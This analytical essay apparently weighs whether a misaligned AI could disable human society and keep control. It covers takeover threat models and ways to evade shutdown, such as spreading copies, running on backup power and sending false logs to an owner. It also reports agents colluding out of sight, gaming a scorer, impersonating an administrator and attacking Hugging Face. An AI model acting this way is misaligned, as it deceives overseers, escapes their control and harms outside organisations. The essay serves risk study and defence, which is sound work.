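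On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers.

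The details are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much an attacker could do with these weaknesses, which may be a long way from a usable attack. Still, two companies found them at about the same time, so a third developer could probably find them too. Defenders can switch to the newer standards, but they have to do it before anyone learns to exploit the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Power companies and hospitals often keep equipment for decades, and some of it will be hard to update.

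## Whether an AI could disable human society

A weakness in widely used cryptography might let an AI into the computer systems of thousands of organizations at once. That would help it meet the reach condition, but the AI would gain little if people could manage without those organizations. Humanity is also harder to disable than a single country, because it has no capital city and nobody commands all its armies. An AI might have advantages that no air force has had, though.

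### Three conquests by small forces

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that an AI would not need almost magical technology to defeat everyone else, even though it might have only a few rented computers after escaping from a laboratory. He bases this on three cases from the early sixteenth century in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*.

| Commander | European soldiers | Opponent | Result | What helped |
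|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital two years after landing | Local allies, smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 at first | The Inca empire, which was larger | Captured the emperor at their first meeting, though full Spanish control took 40 years | Civil war, plague, local allies |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Several powers around the Indian Ocean | Held strategic ports by 1513 | Better ships, local allies, reinforcements |

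Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor comes closest to strategic paralysis. Pizarro promised peace, useful information and gifts, so the emperor let him approach. Pizarro's men then killed the emperor's attendants and took the emperor hostage. The troops nearby backed away, perhaps because they feared for the emperor's life, and Pizarro gave orders through him for months. Pizarro had to reach only one man, who had willingly let him get close. An AI that people had already let into their offices and control rooms would have a similar advantage.

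Cortés also took an emperor hostage and ruled the Aztec capital through him. This worked only as long as people obeyed the emperor. When the residents rebelled, the Spanish had to fight their way out with heavy losses. Cortés came back the next year with at least 80,000 local allies.

Readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that small forces can win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least," but withdrew it after reading three long histories, without explaining why in the essay. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso also had the most modest goal of the conquerors, since he wanted only ports and never tried to subdue the empires behind them.

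The local allies are a bigger problem for the analogy. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a commenter pointed out that Mexico's peoples were rivals who wanted allies against each other. The Spanish also left most local rulers and the tribute system in place. Kokotajlo counts the allies as part of his argument and says they made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. In his view, conquest is "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you," and each victory brings in more allies for the next battle. He suggests that an AI takeover might begin as a war between humans and end with the winning side's AI advisers in charge.

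This is a good answer to the claim that a small force can't win. But it also means Cortés won mostly by assembling a huge army, which is very different from paralyzing an enemy.

Luck mattered too. Kokotajlo estimates that six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He says the same thing very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

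A small AI force might grow quickly. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* relies on the fact that developing an AI model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Using another researcher's estimates, he calculates that the computing power used to develop it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more computers.

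Karnofsky asks whether a population of AIs could win if it worked together against humanity, and leaves why it would do so to later essays. People could try to switch off the computers, but he thinks the AIs would find somewhere safe to run, perhaps on property that human allies had bought, or on a company's own servers while appearing to do its work. If AIs were also running much of the economy by then, as he expects, switching them all off would be very costly.

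The number of copies is a better guide to how much computer work the AIs could do than to how much they could disable. If a hundred copies find a flaw in a program, another million add nothing by finding it again. The copies would also need a robot or a willing human for physical tasks, such as turning a manual valve.

Karnofsky also argues that rival companies and governments, each with its own AI, wouldn't keep one another in check if the AIs sided with each other against humans. That is true, but getting the AIs to cooperate would be the hardest part of a takeover. AIs from rival companies or armies might have quite different goals, and a well-trained one might report the others.

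### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on whether AIs can coordinate comes from an OpenAI test in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later reconstructed what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

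Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answers. But they expected an automated scorer to read their logs and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they started several large projects to fool it.

One agent organized much of this work. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), it took over from an earlier agent whose computing budget was running out. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents the investigators sampled had taken on work that it started. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. The agents went from a first message to a mass attack in about three days, and no human had told them to work together.

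The agents were not trying to seize power. Most that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Coordination was also easier than it would be in a takeover, because the agents all ran on OpenAI's models and a way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible exercise.

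The agents also mistakenly expected OpenAI to check how they got their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had. Instead, hundreds of them broke into an outside company to study the supposed check. Working together did not correct the mistake, and may well have spread it.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI. They read most of the logs with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and their data left out a small fraction of the activity. The figures are therefore approximate, but not by enough to change the conclusion that hundreds of agents had organized themselves.

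### Many states and many armies

Disabling the world's governments would be much harder than attacking one company, because states have separate armed forces with different equipment and leaders.

Having many separate armed forces protects humanity only to the extent that they don't share weaknesses. Suppose an AI has to disable ten armed forces on the same day and has a 90 percent chance against each. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of disabling all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Against thirty, the chance falls to about 4 percent. But suppose all thirty rely on the same software, and the attack works everywhere if that software has a usable flaw and nowhere if it doesn't. If there is a 90 percent chance of such a flaw, the AI has a 90 percent chance of disabling all thirty.

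An AI might not need to disable every government, since some might stay neutral or even take its side. But one large military that still worked could attack the data centers the AI ran on.

### Kinds of dependence

Armies and civilians depend on different things, and some of those things are much easier to replace than others.

| What people depend on | What they lose without it | What they might fall back on |
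|---|---|---|
| Electricity, water and fuel | Basic services and, before long, lives | Generators, stocks and manual controls |
| Telephone and computer networks | The ability to organize at a distance | Radio, couriers and meetings |
| Payments and records | A way to settle who owns and owes what | Cash, paper copies and personal trust |
| AI that does people's jobs | Work that nobody else is doing | Former staff, if they still know how |

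An attacker would mainly have to cut communications to stop organized resistance, but armies have usually had other ways to send orders. The first row matters more to civilians, as it did in Iraq in 1991.

Dependence on AI workers creates a vulnerability that the targets of air campaigns didn't have, because the attacker could already be doing jobs such as accounting and train scheduling. An AI with these jobs wouldn't have to break in, because it could cause a crisis by stopping work or doing it badly. The severity of the crisis would depend on how many jobs people had handed over and whether they could take them back.

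Being able to switch to manual operation is the best protection against most of these losses, as it was in Ukraine's 2015 power cut. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) recommends manual controls for water and energy systems everywhere, along with paper copies of critical records. According to the paper, operators often lack these backups because of the cost or because they trust their digital defenses too much. Skills also disappear over time, so a company that replaced its dispatchers with AI five years ago couldn't return to manual dispatch just by turning the AI off.

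### Copying, speed and systems kept offline

Dubber and Lazar worry mainly about AI weapons that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help. They expect governments to build them, because threatening an enemy's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful way to coerce it. A small state might also want a weapon that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders. The danger is that a government could lose control of such a weapon. Unlike a runaway drone, which soon runs out of fuel, a program can copy itself around the world, and defenders would have to find every copy.

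Dubber and Lazar answer two doubts about whether an AI could disable human society. The first is that AI is too fragile to operate alone. They reply that computer networks are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, because messages follow fixed formats. In 2017, two pieces of malicious software, one of them NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage, though neither could adapt. The second doubt is that an AI model is so large that defenders would notice it being copied. They point out that several big organizations have failed to notice thieves taking hundreds of gigabytes of data.

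Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that such an AI might survive and do a lot of damage. Dubber and Lazar define a catastrophe broadly enough to include the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which left nearly all the world's governments intact. They also concede that an AI spread over many distant machines would suffer delays. An AI that scattered itself to avoid deletion would therefore lose some speed.

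An AI's speed would still help it meet the reach condition, because it could send instructions to thousands of computers within seconds, far faster than any air force could strike. But moving soldiers or fuel would take just as long if an AI gave the orders, and speed wouldn't help against a system the AI couldn't reach.

Armed forces keep some of their most important systems off the internet to protect them from remote attack. Dubber and Lazar recommend splitting up civilian networks too, so that an intruder in a water plant's network can't reach the power company's. Offline equipment can still be sabotaged before it is sold, as when explosives were hidden in pagers that Hezbollah bought. But this kind of sabotage takes months and involves many people who might reveal it.

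The AI would also have to know which systems mattered. American planners were still finding new Iraqi communications targets late in the 1991 war. An AI could read far more documents than those planners could, but people never write down some of the most useful facts. A power company's files might describe every switch without mentioning the retired engineer who would come in and direct operations by telephone in an emergency.

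### Confusion and the Robot Insurgency exercise

An AI might be able to disable a society by making people doubt what they hear, without cutting them off from each other. Some experts expect advanced AI to make battlefield information untrustworthy by producing what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls "fog-of-war machines." Others think AI will transform the economy without giving anyone weapons that can defeat all opponents.

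AI agents have already impersonated people on a small scale. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. They created an account that looked like an administrator's by replacing one letter of the name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word makes software sound like a person. It is fair to warn against inferring motives from the trick, but the account could have fooled the wiki's readers whatever the reason for it.

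*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a RAND tabletop exercise in which the main difficulty was doubt about the attacker's identity. RAND ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times in 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as the US president's most senior security advisers. Across the four runs, 17 players were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. Eleven of the officials played in the last run, which had no analysts.

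The story opens after a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of power and water plants has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted the rest of the country. There are reports of similar attacks abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

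In every run, the players discussed who was behind the attack, because their response depended on it. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

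This is a mild form of psychological paralysis. The advisers could talk to each other and give orders, but they didn't know which orders made sense. This doubt mostly delayed the bigger decisions. They still found some measures that would help in any case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centers.

Once the players knew about the AI, they wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could shut them down. Private companies own most of them, and some come from abroad. Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone networks they would need to coordinate a response. Some players wanted to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

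### What a tabletop exercise can show

RAND's exercise can't show whether an AI could disable human society, because the researchers wrote the attack into the scenario. Nobody played the AI, so it never made a mistake or met a system it couldn't enter. But in the Millennium Challenge war game of 2002, a person commanded the opposing force and found weaknesses that the organizers had not expected.

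An exercise can show what people would look for in a crisis and not find. All four groups, despite their quite different backgrounds, had trouble working out who the attacker was and how to shut machines down, which is some evidence that these gaps are real. But RAND had asked the players to think about who was responsible, so it isn't surprising that they spent so much time on that question.

European officials had similar difficulties in later exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The attackers in the scenario were criminals using a powerful AI model. The officials had not agreed when a wave of attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. Their agencies also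 had no baseline assessment of how vulnerable critical infrastructure was to such attacks, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. An attacker that had spent months inside those systems might know their weak points better than the government did.

### The limits of current models

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and thought its report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing.

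In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR again judged the catastrophic risks from the July models to be low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If so, the models' limited capability may not protect people for long, because such models could help build more capable ones.

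Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that today's agents can do a great deal, but not reliably. He thinks this gap between capability and reliability protects against a sudden takeover for now, though he expects it to close eventually. Reliability would matter a lot in an attack on many targets at once. A software company can use an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten because it can fix the failures, but an attacker who fails against one target in ten leaves many defenders still functioning and warns all of them.

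People may struggle to tell when these limits have stopped protecting them. Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to pass the tests.

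## Whether an AI could keep humans disabled without killing them

If an AI did stop the world's governments and armies from acting together for a day, people would start to recover almost at once, as they did in nearly every earlier campaign. To keep control, the AI would have to prevent that recovery for years or make it harmless.

### Power to and power over

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes "power to", the capacity to do a wide range of things, from "power over", the ability to make other people do what they otherwise wouldn't.

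One person can gain "power to", the ability to do things, without anyone else losing it. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can do more too. But when someone gains illegitimate "power over" another person, that person always loses by it. An AI could therefore become extremely capable without disempowering anybody, so anyone who predicts that it will disempower us has to explain how.

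Strategic paralysis stops people from acting together, but it doesn't give the attacker control over them. If a gang cuts a city's telephone lines, the police can't organize a search for the gang, but the gang also has a harder time giving the police orders.

Bales describes three ways in which an AI might disempower people, and each can happen without the others:

| Form | What people lose | Example |
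|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate control | An AI forces engineers to maintain its data centers |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good life | An AI takes so much land and energy that people struggle to grow food, though it never gives them an order |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the course of civilization | People live well on Earth while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the galaxy |

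A takeover has to disenfranchise people, but it doesn't have to ruin their daily lives. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise define permanent disempowerment as losing any meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, with no realistic way to get it back, though people might still be alive and even prosperous. They also warn that showing an AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that the harm would be permanent. People live in many different places and circumstances, and some would probably adapt.

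### What an AI would need from people

An AI that relied on paralysis would have to disable things at least as fast as people repaired them, as in the earlier example of the 100 targets. It would also have to counter whatever people improvised. Officials who had lost their telephones might meet in a school gym. Malicious software could lock the gym's electronic doors, but someone could take a door off its hinges. To break up the meeting, the AI would need robots or people there.

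The AI would also need much of what it was attacking. Large data centers draw tens to hundreds of megawatts each, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), and rely on cooling, water and fiber-optic links. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a concentrated supply chain for advanced chips, which depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, factories run by Taiwan's TSMC, and memory from a few Korean and American firms. These suppliers depend on one another, so an AI that captured one company or country still couldn't make these chips itself.

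The AI could manage without chip factories for years, but it would need people to keep the electricity on from the first week. If it ran on 100,000 chips, and 5 percent of the working ones failed each year without being replaced, it would still have about 60,000 after ten years. But a gas-fired power station stops soon after gas stops arriving, and someone has to repair the pumps that cool the data center.

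An AI that depended on the power grid could not use some of the simplest ways to paralyze a society. A long blackout would make it harder for people to organize, but it would also shut down the AI's data centers once their backup fuel ran out. Like the Russians when they invaded Ukraine, the AI would want the power stations to keep working. It would therefore have to keep engineers at work while keeping soldiers and officials helpless, which would be hard because they all use the same telephone networks and may live in the same houses.

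### Robots, collaborators and repeated attacks

Robots could eventually do the engineers' jobs, but the AI would need a whole economy of them, including robots to mine metal, run factories and repair other robots. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that power supplies, cooling and data centers grow only as fast as someone can build them, however quickly the software improves. For illustration, it assumes that effective physical computing capacity grows at 25 percent a year, doubling about every three years. A very capable AI with good robots might build much faster than that, but it would still have to get the first factories from people, who could refuse.

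Human collaborators could help sooner, as local allies helped Cortés. An AI could hire people, some of whom might not know they were working for an AI.

Bales thinks trade might serve an AI better than force. If it used force, people might try to shut it down using other AIs they still controlled. If several AIs were competing for power, people could also side with some of them against the rest. But an AI that relied on trade would have to leave the economy working, so people would still have working banks, telephones and AI systems and would not be paralyzed.

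Collaborators may also be unreliable, as many of Russia's agents in Ukraine were. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests making it harder for an AI to recruit helpers. Cloud providers, financial services and freelancing sites could check that their customers are human, and publicity campaigns could urge people not to cooperate with a rogue AI. These measures make the most sense early on. Once an AI controlled a town's food supply, a publicity campaign probably wouldn't persuade many people there to refuse to work for it.

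Bales argues that an AI would have a reason to rule people only in a "Goldilocks zone," where it is strong enough to control them but weak enough to need their labor or fear their resistance. Bales leaves open whether any AI will ever be in this zone. A much stronger AI would gain little by giving people orders, but it could still take the resources they live on, so being useless to it wouldn't make them safe.

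The AI could instead keep attacking. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have mostly limited cyberattacks to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. Those changes could make repeated attacks more effective, but once people had switched to manual controls, the AI would have to start destroying equipment or threatening the people who use it. An AI that kept attacking the power grid would also damage its own electricity supply, whereas the Allies could keep bombing Germany's fuel plants because their planes didn't run on German fuel.

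### Waiting until people are unnecessary

An AI could avoid most of these problems by waiting to attack until it no longer needed anyone. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI would be in no hurry once people had lost control, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

That is right if people have lost control for good, but an AI that still needs people to run its power stations hasn't reached that point. Every year it waited, its developers might discover its aims or replace it with a newer model, or a rival AI might act first. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control. The article adds that they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and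 resisting shutdown.

Waiting is still the most convincing answer to the problem of dependence, because the AI wouldn't have to build the robots secretly. Companies might build them anyway to save money, and governments might let AI run more of their work. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone doesn't disempower people, who may still be able to overrule the AI or replace it. But if people lost those options one at a time, the AI might take over without ever attacking or paralyzing anyone. This possibility makes takeover more plausible but gives little support to the theory of paralysis.

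### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people die in expectation, with about a 25 percent chance that everyone dies. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

He gets the 25 percent by adding the chances of three dangers. The largest is industrial expansion, in which AIs boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere for materials. He gives that a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. He adds about 5 percent for killing during the takeover and 4 percent for AIs that actively want people dead. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent.

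Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion is this low because he thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive might then be enough for an AI to spare them. He thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that an AI would have such a motive, either because it cares a little about people or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, might reward it for sparing them.

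One reader replied that they would put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with all the power and no reason to spare people would end up killing everyone, so by the reader's estimate, the chance of extinction would be at least 85 percent. They disagree mainly over one guess about an AI's motives, which nobody can check yet.

A slight preference for sparing people would protect them much less during the takeover, because acting on it might cause the AI to fail. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI is more likely to kill a large share of humanity, because it would have more trouble ensuring success otherwise. If it won only partial control, it might also kill people afterwards to keep its position. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could add to the deaths. But he notes that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a while.

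A weak AI would also need human workers the most. According to The Sociable, RAND's May 2025 report on extinction from AI listed the ability to survive without human maintainers as one requirement for an AI to cause human extinction. A weak AI probably couldn't do that, so it would need to keep some people alive. It would have more reason to kill the soldiers and officials who might organize against it and spare the people who ran its power stations.

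### Levin's objection

John Clark Levin, who wrote a reply to Greenblatt, thinks such in-between outcomes are unlikely. He expects an AI to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone.

Levin's main reason is that people would fight back if an AI's factories began to make the Earth uninhabitable. Billions would die as a side effect only if the AI had already disempowered everyone almost instantly. The AI would also have to care about people just enough to disempower them rather than kill them, even though that would probably take more effort, but not enough to mind killing billions of them later. He thinks it more likely that people would defeat the AI early or that it would exterminate them to end the threat.

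He adds that societies often hold out until their defenses fail and then suffer terribly. An army may protect civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but massacres can follow soon after its defeat. He also compares takeover to plane crashes. Roughly half of fatal crashes kill everyone on board, and few kill about half the passengers.

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, or a tiny number survive in zoo-like conditions | 29 percent |
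| An AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people | 8 percent |
| An AI kills fewer than 1 percent of people | 63 percent |

Levin's table covers all futures, including those without a takeover. Given a takeover, he expects about 89 percent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent. He doesn't show how he gets this figure, but it follows if the first two rows are the takeovers and half of humanity dies on average in the 8 percent of middle cases. The expected share of people killed is then (29 + 4)/37, or 89 percent.

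That calculation counts nothing in the last row as a takeover, although a bloodless takeover would belong there. If 10 of that row's 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, the expected share of deaths would fall from 89 percent to 33/47, or 70 percent. Levin appears to have left out bloodless takeover when he calculated the 89 percent, and if he did, the figure isn't evidence against it.

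His point about resistance is more persuasive than the number. An AI that disabled people slowly or incompletely would give them a reason to fight and time to organize. But he gives too little weight to an AI's need for workers. Conquerors have often spared people whose labor they wanted, even after hard fighting. The comparison with plane crashes also fails here, because an AI could choose whom to spare, while nobody steers a crashing plane to save particular passengers.

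Even an AI that tried to spare everyone might kill a great many people, as the delayed deaths in Iraq after the 1991 bombing suggest. Years of paralysis could do much more harm, unless the AI kept power and water systems running or let people repair them.

### Scenarios in which the AI chooses to kill

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed story about the near future. In one of its two endings, misaligned AIs take over without a war. People trust them and let them build a huge robot economy, and for a while most people live comfortably. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of further expansion. By then robots do the work, so the AIs no longer need people.

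Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want to stop superhuman AI development, tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, escapes while it still depends on human industry. It secretly releases a disease that kills many people and leaves the survivors more dependent on AI for treatments and to replace lost workers. Everyone dies later, after Sable has developed much better technology. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible route and don't claim to predict the details.

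In both stories, the AI keeps most people alive until it no longer needs them, then kills them. Sable's disease is closer to strategic paralysis, since it weakens people without stopping the economy. But neither AI spends years suppressing people who know they have an enemy. In *AI 2027*, people willingly cooperate until shortly before they die.

The stories show that people can be very worried about AI without expecting it to keep a hostile population paralyzed, but they aren't evidence about how likely any of these events are, because the writers chose what happens. Yudkowsky and Soares's story is also a reply to Levin, because it gives an AI a reason to kill some people early and then stop for a time.

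### Disabling an AI spread across the world

Governments might have to try to paralyze the AI instead. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three methods that the United States could in theory use worldwide, alone and at short notice. The United States could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses, shut down the Internet, or release specialized AI programs to delete the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer concludes that none of these methods is likely to be reliable.

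Nobody knows how much equipment the electromagnetic pulses would damage, and ordinary buildings would protect some of it. Each explosion would strongly affect only a limited area, so a global attack would take many weapons. Other nuclear powers might think the attack was the start of a nuclear war and fire back. The pulses could also do more harm to people than to the AI, by knocking out the electricity and communications people would need to fight it.

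The Internet has no single off switch, and when one route fails, traffic can often take another. Even a successful shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI running, and people would have to find and delete those copies without using the Internet. The specialized programs don't exist yet, and they might get out of control too.

Governments trying to disable an AI would face many of the same problems an AI would face in disabling humanity. If the AI had copies in many data centers, losing one would hardly matter, much as Iran's mosaic defense was meant to survive the loss of a headquarters. Governments would have to find nearly all the copies, disable them at about the same time, and delete them before someone or something restored a backup. An AI could also copy itself much faster than an army can train a new general.

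Vermeer deliberately considers an extreme case, in which the AI is spreading worldwide and can survive without human maintainers, and leaves out more limited measures such as cutting power to particular data centers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a more hopeful case, in which the AI has reached only a few data centers that are easy to find and switch off. It warns that finding a rogue AI could otherwise be very difficult or effectively impossible.

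Even knowing where an AI is running might not be enough to shut it down. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that American officials couldn't quickly and legally cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials had identified. In an emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

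Cutting an AI's power would still be difficult in practice. In two recent events, data centers kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid. Backup fuel eventually runs out, but an AI might move before then. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the AI could move to many smaller, less visible sites. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the AI can set itself up elsewhere before officials detect it and issue an order.

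An AI could also interfere with the decision to shut it down. In one example, an AI agent has broken into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending its owner false activity logs. The owner sees nothing wrong and has no reason to call anyone. The AI has caused a small case of psychological paralysis without disabling any machines.

If an AI did need human maintainers, contrary to Vermeer's assumption, people might not have to find every copy of it, because the workers who supply data centers with electricity, cooling and spare parts could stop. But hospitals and water plants use some of the same electricity, and the workers would have to agree on a plan while the AI was trying to stop them from organizing.
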